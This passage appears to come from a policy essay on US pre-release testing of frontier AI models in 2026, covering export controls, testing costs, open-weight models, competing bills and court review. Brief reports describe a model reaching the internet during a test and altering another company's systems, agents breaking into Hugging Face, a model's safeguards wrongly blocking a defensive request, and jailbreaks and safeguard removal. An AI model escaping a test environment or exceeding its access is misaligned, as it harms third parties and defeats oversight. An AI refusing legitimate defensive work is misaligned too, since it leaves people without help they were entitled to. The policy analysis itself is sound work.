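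He also grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. On this milder reading, the government learned that a public model's safeguards had failed, used the only quick power it had, and stopped using it 18 days later, once the company had made security commitments. It never formally required anyone to apply for anything, and a departing White House adviser ruled out formal licensing in July. Both companies have since released stronger models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the review has not stopped frontier progress, though outsiders can't tell whether it delayed or changed any of those releases.

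The government's history with Anthropic makes the milder reading harder to accept. Since February the Defense Department had been fighting the company in court and trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". A jailbreak in Anthropic's newest model gave any officials who wanted to punish the company a very good opportunity. But the government also held back OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the department and was not in a comparable dispute. That suggests that at least part of the concern was about what the models could do. The companies were still treated differently, since one received an order and the other a request.

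Conner is right that for several weeks two leading American developers could not offer their best models to the public without the government's consent. In the terms used for the six rules, Anthropic faced a blocking power and OpenAI acted as though it faced an approval requirement. No public evidence supports the further charge that officials used this position to obtain things unrelated to safety. The secrecy is not evidence either way, because it would hide a political demand just as effectively as a sensible list of hacking tests.

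### Whether this counts against a testing law

The Commerce Department imposed the controls under export law, not a testing statute. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The controls were triggered by the jailbreak, which a private company found after the launch, and not by a government test. The department could have sent the same letter on 12 June even if Congress had rejected every testing bill. The lack of a testing law therefore did not protect Anthropic from the gatekeeping that some opponents of such laws fear.

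Critics of mandatory review can answer that export controls are a clumsy emergency tool, and that the government had to give a reason, however brief, for using them. A statute that sent every frontier model to officials before release would give them a routine opportunity to ask developers for concessions. The voluntary review already worked a little like this. Officials treated Fable 5 as its first test case, so the order created an expectation that developers would cooperate, and export law provided a way to punish those that didn't. A compulsory review might strengthen that expectation while leaving export controls available as punishment.

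That is a good argument against a statute that only gives officials early access. It is weaker against one that also specifies which dangers they may test for, when they must finish and how a company can challenge the officials. Conner wants Congress to write such limits, while giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model. He also wants the limits to apply whatever legal authority the government uses. Otherwise, an official who found the testing law too demanding could go back to export controls, which would still require no test.

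China's experience suggests that publishing the rules would not be enough to prevent political control over which models are released. China's pass marks are public but still partly political, and a rule against disguised licences did not stop the filing requirement from working like one. A country that wants to prevent such control needs courts that will enforce the limits against the government, and quickly enough that a company can afford to wait for a ruling.

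Legislators could also avoid much of the risk by requiring developers to test their own models and publish the results, with no waiting period before release. Officials would then have almost nothing to bargain with. This rule would do less to stop a dangerous release, which is why some supporters of testing want more. But fear of political control is mainly a reason to oppose official discretion over release dates, and people who have that fear can still favour testing. Protect Democracy, for example, is suing over the secret framework, which reportedly excludes openly published models, yet it says on its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), that frontier models should be "rigorously tested for safety and security".

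## Effects on small developers, open-weight models and foreign competitors

A testing rule can keep companies out of the market even if officials apply it honestly. If the tests cost every developer about the same, they burden the smallest most, which gives large companies a commercial reason to ask for them. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replied that the resulting scrutiny could entrench the largest companies.

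### Testing as a fixed cost

Suppose a law requires tests that cost a hypothetical $5 million per model, regardless of how much the developer spent on training. The tests would add 250% to the cost of a $2 million training run, 5% to a $100 million run and 0.5% to a $1 billion run.

Testing costs will keep shrinking as a share of the largest developers' budgets unless they grow as fast as training costs. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for training a 2026 frontier model, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020.

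Waiting for a review also costs money. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell would lose that much during a 30-day review, which is twice the price of the tests. A large company can keep selling its previous model, and probably already knows the few outside testers.

The published cost estimates are mostly for rules that cover much more than testing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add as much as 17% to development costs. €400,000 is over a fifth of the cost of a $2 million training run, but less than 0.05% of the cost of a $1 billion one. Frontier tests could easily cost more. One evaluator quoted $50,000 to $100,000 for information about a single unpublished software flaw. At that price, a test using 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2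 million before anyone ran it.

### Where to put the threshold

The usual remedy is to exempt small developers, as the main American laws and proposals do. The table applies three kinds of threshold to the $5 million tests.

| Rule applies to | $2 million run | $100 million run | $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer | 250% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Runs costing over $100 million | Exempt | Exempt, but only just | 0.5% |
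| Runs using over 10^26 operations | Exempt | Depends on the price of computing | 0.5% |
| Developers with revenue over $500 million | Exempt for a start-up | Exempt for a start-up | Exempt for a start-up with rich investors |

A cost threshold makes compliance costs jump suddenly. A developer that has spent $100 million and wants to spend $2 million more on training would have to pay $7 million for the improvement. Some developers would stop just below the threshold or look for ways to avoid reporting part of their spending. *Red Teaming AI Policy* warns that high compliance costs give companies a reason to get around as much of the law as they can.

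Computing power is easier to check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate it before training, and that whoever runs the computers may be able to verify it. But the report advises lawmakers not to rely on computing power alone. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and the price halves, the same threshold will cover a $50 million training run, and $5 million of tests will add 10% to its cost instead of 5%. More developers also cross a fixed threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count by Epoch AI of 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, six of them released within two months.

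A revenue threshold limits the burden on companies that cross it, since a $5 million expense is 1% of $500 million in revenue. However, it would exempt a start-up that raised $1 billion from investors and trained a frontier model before it had any customers. Revenue is also a poor measure of how widely an open-weight model is used, because millions of people can use one without paying its developer.

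Legislators could instead base the requirement on what a model can do, which is closer to what they care about. But then someone has to test the model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A cheap first screen would help. If it cost $50,000, it would add 2.5% to the cost of a $2 million training run, and only developers whose models did well on the dangerous tasks would go on to the full $5 million testing programme.

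A start-up whose model did well would still face the full bill at once. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) analyzes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and calls this a "tollbooth". She argues that its effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays, neither of which OpenAI had specified. The government could pay for a company's first full round of tests, or fund all tests from a levy on revenue. New York already charges large developers for the office that oversees them. Public funding would leave the start-up with only the delay, which a law could shorten by requiring tests without a waiting period.

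The White House's voluntary framework handles small developers badly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Many companies with less advanced models will probably be exempt. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were largely absent when officials previewed the framework. A small company that hopes to reach the frontier next year can't budget for a threshold it isn't allowed to see, while its largest competitors have been briefed on it.

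### Why open-weight models need different tests

A developer can fix or withdraw a hosted model, but not one whose weights it has published. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported that removing them from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which people accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change.

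These are good reasons to test an open-weight model more thoroughly before release, and differently. The imaginary company's safeguards blocked 1,000 out of 1,000 requests for help with attacking a hospital. That result is useful evidence if customers can reach the model only through the company's app, but it means very little if anyone can download the model, because an attacker will start by removing the safeguards. Testers should therefore remove them too, and then fine-tune the model for hacking, as an attacker would.

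This is a serious problem for an approval requirement, because a hosted model with strong hacking skills might pass thanks to its safeguards, while the same model offered as a download would fail. If all frontier models have such skills, nobody could publish the weights of one. An authority that held developers responsible for every later version would discourage open release further, since developers can't control what others do with a copy. Developers of open models had a similar fear about California's SB 1047.

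Milder rules don't have this effect, because under them a developer can test its model, publish the results and then publish the weights. The EU's duty to test covers both open-weight and closed models with systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues note reports that Mistral, a French company known for open weights, had committed to the Code of Practice.

Özcan and colleagues would go further and have developers release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. Developers could adopt that standard themselves, but a regulator that enforced it before release would be running an approval system. A law could instead require developers to offer a model only as a hosted service for a short period, so that outsiders can test it before the weights are published. The developer would still make the final decision, but only after hearing from people who had tried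 to misuse the model. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model 11 days after launching it.

### The exemption of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, White House officials told selected companies that the voluntary framework left out open models. According to Axios, the text also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. But Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told the industry the same day that they might extend the framework to open models. By 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) had relayed a WIRED report that officials planned to include open models once those models reached the frontier. The framework was still secret in October, so outsiders couldn't check whether officials had included them.

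Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argued that a review before release suits a closed model, which its developer still controls, but that users of an open model soon create thousands of variants. He said a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days and would still leave users with a "misleading government-approved glow". He also expected mandatory tests to lead to licensing, favour companies that can absorb months of legal costs, and help China by slowing American open models. He would rather test the systems that people run, including their tools and network access.

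A failed test would stay informative, even though Oktenli is right that a pass would soon mean little. If the original model can break into a hospital network, its variants probably can too, and fine-tuning may make some of them better at it. Testing systems in use would help a bank decide what to install, but it wouldn't help against criminals, who won't submit their systems for testing.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), published in Tech Policy Press, argues against the exemption for open-weight models. Its best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy saw no reason to exempt the new version from the tests just because its weights would be public. It is hard to disagree,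 since Meta would be less able to correct a mistake once the weights were public.

He is less convincing when he plays down the difference between open and closed models. He points out that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them, or by distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. But a company that offers fine-tuning of a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off the customer.

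MacCarthy and Oktenli agree more than their headlines suggest. Both want the level of scrutiny to depend on a model's abilities, and Oktenli would also encourage open developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat. The main difference is that MacCarthy would make testing compulsory and ban models that fail. Someone who shares Oktenli's worry about licensing could still support compulsory testing.

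### Anthropic's proposals and its interests

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it competes with companies that give theirs away. In July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, some people accused the company of wanting one. Dario Amodei denied this on 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using open models with dangerous abilities would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

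Amodei proposed three other measures: tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wanted to use tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous, and mentioned research into training methods that might make them safer.

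*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, considers the position defensible but notes that a rich company can bear the costs more easily than a small open-source team. It calls a capability threshold with an exemption for small developers "the right structure", and adds that AI companies should not set the threshold alone. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* supports the testing proposal but is harsher about the other measures, describing Anthropic's focus on distillation by Chinese companies as an indirect way of eliminating its main open-source competitors.

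The charge of self-interest therefore fits the proposal on distillation better than the one on testing, because a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's product directly, while the tests would apply to its own models first. Large developers also disagree about how much testing they want. Axios reported that Anthropic had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI backed a version without them. OpenAI had as much reason as Anthropic to want compulsory tests if they were mainly an easy way to shut out competitors.

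None of this proves that Anthropic's motives are pure, but legislators don't need to know whether they are. They can remove most of the commercial advantage by setting the threshold themselves and sparing new entrants the full cost of testing.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was priced much lower than comparable American models. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had much influence on Kimi K3.

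K3 made an old objection to mandatory testing more pressing. If American developers have to test their models and Chinese developers don't, the law burdens only the American developers, and customers can switch to an untested Chinese model. The voluntary framework faces the same criticism. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models). Others told Axios that leaving out open models could give Chinese developers an edge, because many of the best open models are Chinese.

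The burden of required testing depends mostly on how long it delays release. If Chinese models are five months behind American ones, a compulsory 30-day wait would use up a fifth of the American developers' market lead. If the gap were one month, the wait would eliminate it. Tests with no waiting period would be much less of a burden, and an extra 0.5% on the cost of a training run can't explain much of K3's price advantage.

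Testing American models also has a benefit even if foreign developers don't test theirs. The House Homeland Security Committee says that in September 2026 an American developer found that the newest open model from China's Z.ai could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Anthropic's tests had therefore given software maintainers some warning that anyone would soon be able to download a model with this ability. Without those tests, defenders might have first learned of it from the open model.

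### Could a market-access rule work against a download?

Just Security proposes to remove the unfairness by requiring every model, foreign or domestic, to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control before it enters the American market. The government could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. China already makes foreign developers pass its own screening before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, so it would have trouble calling the rule discriminatory.

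Officials need Moonshot's cooperation to examine K3 before publication, but afterwards they can download it like anyone else. A published Chinese model is therefore easier to obtain for testing than an unreleased American one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has already carried out a preliminary analysis of K3.

Enforcing a failing result would be harder, and the difficulty would depend on the user. The government could act against Moonshot's own service in the United States. It could also, as MacCarthy recommends, order Hugging Face to remove the weights and American cloud companies to stop running them. Those orders would matter for the largest models. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory, so most people who want to run it have to rent machines.

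American companies that build products on a banned model would be harder to find. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open models were already widely used in the American economy, and that their use was often hard to track because companies can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside other products. An honest company would comply once it knew which model it was using. The government might have to make suppliers disclose which model their product contains before it could enforce anything else.

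The rule would hardly affect a criminal who had saved a copy or rented servers abroad. MacCarthy compares the ban to laws against guns and copyright infringement, which governments enforce imperfectly but still find worthwhile. The comparison with guns makes the ban look easier to enforce than it would be, because nobody can copy a gun for free. Copyright is a closer comparison, and copyright law has kept pirated films out of cinemas but not off the internet.

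A market-access rule therefore answers the competition objection better than the security one. It would stop an untested foreign model from openly taking customers from tested American ones, but a determined attacker could still use the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly thinks export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

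A ban would also take tools away from defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company tried to use a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face instead used Z.ai's open GLM 5.2 on its own computers. A rule banning every capable open model that got a bad score on a hacking test would have removed that option, so lawmakers would need an exception for defensive work.

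The US government has so far avoided a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, described procurement limits, technical measures against distillation and support for American open models as of October. The administration had earlier considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That would give hosts a strong reason to test the models, though small hosts might stop offering them.

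Amodei thinks testing has to be global to be effective, and that China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. Just Security suggests a neutral international testing agency. China's existing chatbot tests would be little help, because they focus on other risks and apply to services inside mainland China. A Chinese company that only uploads weights for foreigners to download may not have to take those tests.

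## Whether a failed test should stop a release: the competing American proposals

By December 2026, members of Congress, senators' staff and two AI companies had produced many competing plans for a federal AI law. Nearly all would have someone other than the developer test frontier models, but they differ on what should happen when a model does badly. OpenAI's plan would let the developer release it anyway, while Senator Adam Schiff's would require approval before any advanced model is released.

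In June, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill kept the draft's core but dropped its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

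In September, OpenAI renewed its call for binding federal rules, and the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, wrote that nobody had published a text. Maria Cantwell, who was not part of those talks, released her own principles in October. That month Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

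*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills as of 4 December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Schiff had announced the MONITOR Act. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had turned their November outline of the SAFE AI Act into a discussion draft, and Maloy's support made it the only one of the three backed by a Republican.

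| Proposal | Who tests or assesses | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI | Nothing, CAISI only recommends |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Licensed private auditors | Unclear |
| Anthropic's framework, June | The developer and an outside evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private auditors | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
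| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks, September | Disputed | A government order, open to challenge in court |
| Cantwell's principles, October | Government and third parties | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Evaluators without a licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failing federal standards, or the Commerce Secretary |
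| MONITOR Act, December | Private verification organisations | Lack of approval |

### Which models, and who would test them

All of these proposals target a handful of companies, but they use different criteria to select them. Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because developers can meet the spending threshold instead of the revenue one, the rule could cover a well-funded start-up with no customers.

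The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies starting at 10^26 operations. Its most demanding duty, assessment by a licensed private auditor, applies only to companies that over three years have both had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The rich start-up would escape that duty until its revenue passed the threshold, although the government could still order it to stop.

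Negotiators have found it harder to agree on who should do the testing. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz has told reporters he wants a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call. OpenAI favors the government as tester. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that testing for national security risks takes expertise and resources that no state can fully replicate.

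Khan gives a practical reason to agree. Governments usually turn to licensed private assessors when officials have too much work to handle themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. She thinks government testers might be quicker to set up than a new private industry, and easier to keep independent.

A familiar weakness of private auditors is that the companies they audit pay them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors under the Illinois law to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks a federal regulator could prevent this with detailed rules on conflicts of interest and who gets a licence.

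The July bill also gives auditors an incentive to put their doubts in writing. An auditor loses its licence if a client's model turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the client ignored. In its June framework, Anthropic suggests that an agency rate the evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign good ones to companies at random. Its October draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

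### What would happen to the hospital model

The imaginary company's model, which can break into simulated hospital networks, is again ready on 1 March and due for release on 1 April.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the model before release, once the centre had the staff and expertise. It could recommend fixes. The company would publish the findings and explain its response, but could still release the model on 1 April. Khan calls this "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She considers it workable for most purposes but weakest against catastrophes, because a company can release a model despite a published warning, and a later lawsuit doesn't undo the harm.

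The warning would still have some force, because a company that released the model against CAISI's advice could hardly tell a court later that nobody had foreseen an attack on a hospital. That would matter much more to a company with a lot to lose than to one that would go bankrupt anyway.

Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if a company failed to complete or publish the required reports, hired an evaluator who was unqualified or not independent, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options that legislators can combine, so its framework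 is compatible with quite a weak law as well as a strong one.

The first House draft did not clearly say what would happen if an auditor concluded that a company's precautions were useless. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports penalties of up to $1 million a day, but Bullock points out that the clear offences were things like failing to hire an auditor or withholding records.

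The July bill fills part of that gap. An auditor who decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or in-house use. For lesser problems, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate. Later regulations would determine when the company must make the fix. The hospital model could go on sale on 1 April unless the Secretary had already suspended it, and the Secretary could also suspend it after release.

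Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would require earlier tests, with government evaluators testing a model before the company used it internally, so the imaginary company's own staff might still be waiting for it in March. The model would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it. The MONITOR Act would require the company to get approval before releasing the model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

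Another bill would let officials stop models without relying on a test. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a July proposal that would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to take emergency action. Officials could use this power in response to an intelligence report or an actual attack, but without access to test results, they would mostly learn about a dangerous model after it had hurt someone.

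### Who has to prove what

Because test results are often ambiguous, a law's default rule for inconclusive results matters as much as its safety standard. Suppose ten models get worrying but inconclusive scores, and two are dangerous. If developers must prove their models are safe, all ten stay off the market, including the eight harmless ones. If the government must prove danger, developers can release all ten. Better tests would reduce the number of doubtful cases, but until then the legislature has to choose between blocking some harmless models and allowing some dangerous ones.

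In the September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would do this, but the revised FRONTIER Act would not, which is why Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills.

In the July version, auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass even if it carried more risk than a less useful model that failed. Two auditors could also agree on every test result but reach different verdicts because one expected the model to help cure more diseases.

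An emergency order under the same bill requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the Secretary must show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports it. This standard is lower than it sounds, because the bill defines the phrase as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk, defined much as in California's SB 53, need only be foreseeable and material. A risk can therefore be present even if the disaster is years away. A government lawyer could argue that the hospital model met this definition on the day it went on sale.

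Anthropic's framework includes an option that would limit officials much more. The agency could act only on one of the four listed violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. This would stop an official from inventing a danger. But CAISI's classified tests might show the hospital model defeating real security software, while an outside evaluator with plenty of time and access but no clearance found nothing serious. The agency would then know that the model was dangerous but have no grounds for stopping it.

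In June, Anthropic said that the power to block models should go beyond the proposals then before Congress. The October draft let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill in Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws.

### How long a company would wait for a judge

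The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets out a detailed appeal process. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and without a technical assessment. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.

The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary or a hearing officer must hold the hearing and issue a decision within 30 days of the request. A provisional order expires after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. By then the Secretary must either make a full written finding and issue a final order, or allow the release. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a fresh finding.

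Courts could not normally review the order until it became final. Delay costs the imaginary company $5 million a day, so a provisional order lasting the full 45 days would cost it $225 million before a judge looked at the evidence. If the company asked for a hearing immediately, it could reduce this to 37 days, or $185 million. If it then sued, the district court in Washington, D.C. would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

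The controls on Fable 5 in June lasted 18 days, so the FRONTIER Act would not have got Anthropic into court any sooner unless the company had a constitutional claim, which the bill lets courts hear at any time. But the Secretary would have had to state the basis for the order, tell Anthropic from the start what would get it lifted, and send a copy to Congress within three days.

The bill would also close off the route the government took. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the emergency power as the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A Commerce Department order that used export law for that purpose would be unenforceable. The phrase "on the ground" is the weak point, because an official who said the controls were meant to keep ordinary trade secrets from a foreign rival could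 argue that the bill did not apply.

Other proposals would bring in a judge earlier. One of Anthropic's options would require the agency to sue whenever it wants to stop a model. In an emergency the agency could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The Senate negotiators were planning to let companies challenge a decision in federal court, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying the act's emergency power is for "a serious and immediate danger".

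### What a review would have done to Anthropic's 2026 releases

Critics of review before release worry about delays even where companies can appeal. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with Fable 5.1 in between. It therefore announced three new versions in the 216 days after Mythos Preview, or one every 72 days on average. The table shows what would have happened if a government review had started only when each model was otherwise ready for release.

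| Model | Actual date | With a 30-day review | With a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 7 May | 6 July |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 July | 7 September |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 9 December | 7 February 2027 |

A 30-day review would have taken about two-fifths of the average gap between models. Every model would have arrived a month late, but the company could have kept building the next one during the review, so the delay would not have grown from one model to the next. A 90-day review would have been longer than the average gap. Fable 5 would have been ready while officials were still examining Mythos Preview, and a sensible company might have dropped the older model and submitted only the newer one.

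These are worst cases, because a government review can run alongside the company's own testing. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview 42 days before the announcement. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on observations made 47 days before that model came out. If officials had started at the same points, a 30-day review would have delayed neither model. A 90-day review would have delayed the first by 48 days and the second by 43. The early versions differed from the released models, so officials would have needed a few days at the end to check what had changed.

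The sponsors of the Great American AI Act seem to have considered a month-long review acceptable. They wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that industry and safety experts agreed the president's voluntary 30-day review was an important step.

A waiting period could delay later models if the law also covers use inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act would, because developers use each model to help build the next. In the extreme case, where no work on a new model can begin until staff can use the previous one, a 30-day wait would lengthen every 72-day cycle to 102 days. Anthropic would go from about five new versions a year to between three and four, or to about two with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, since much of the work doesn't depend on having the latest model.

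Supporters who think AI research is moving dangerously fast would welcome the delay to research. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI enforce limits on how fast companies' models gain capabilities, and Hashim and colleagues regard this power as the Act's most important feature. Legislators who don't think research is moving too fast could protect its pace by letting a small group of staff use a model under close monitoring while the tests continue.

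### When the testers run out of time

OpenAI's blueprint sets a deadline for CAISI to finish testing a model. If CAISI misses it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty. The deadline prevents officials from blocking a release by delaying the tests, but it also makes the strength of the testing requirement depend on CAISI's capacity to carry it out.

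If five developers each produced a new top model every 72 days, CAISI would have about 25 to evaluate in a year. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about 23 a year since its first agreements with developers in August 2024, so the workload looks manageable. But those evaluations had no statutory deadline, and some were of models that were already public.

Suppose each evaluation occupies one team for a full 30-day review, so that a team can do 12 a year. Two teams could do 24, almost enough for 25 models a year if the models arrived at regular intervals. If three companies submitted models in the same week, the third would go on sale untested. If Congress then cut the budget and CAISI lost one team, 13 of the 25 models would be released without an evaluation, even though the law had not changed.

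The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. If the centre spent all of it on 25 models, each would get $4 million. OpenAI also wants the centre to set standards, certify private assessors and learn to measure how far AI is speeding up AI research. If those tasks took half the money, each model would get $2 million. Congress could also provide less than the authorised amount when it passes the budget, because an authorisation only permits spending.

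Khan expects the main shortage to be of staff, because tests are fairly cheap to run but experts can earn far more at the companies. CAISI has also been losing senior staff to the White House, and in November it had no permanent leader. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director under the House draft. A Secretary who wanted fewer evaluations could leave the job empty.

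Khan objects that a rule of this kind could let a model be released untested because the regulator is busy. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extra 30 days would usually let CAISI finish, but it would cost the imaginary company $150 million and give officials a new way to pressure it. Congress could reduce that danger by allowing only one extension and making CAISI state which test it still had to run. Alternatively, a qualified private evaluator could take over when CAISI is late. The model would then get some independent testing, though possibly without the classified tests that only the government can run.

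Starting dates pose a similar problem. The early House draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and OpenAI also wants a federal law to override state rules on frontier safety. Khan warns that if the override took effect before CAISI had working methods, neither state nor federal rules would apply for a time. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, but it and the other two December bills leave stronger state laws in place, so a slow start would do less damage.

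### Whether releasing a model is speech

Any federal power to hold back a model is likely to face a free-speech challenge. A strong line of American law supports Daniel Castro's objection that AI models resemble publishing, and the Cato Institute, in its guide to the House draft, named free expression as a subject for further work.

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means blocking speech or publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down newspapers as public nuisances. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

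In a second line of cases, courts have treated software as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and American export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

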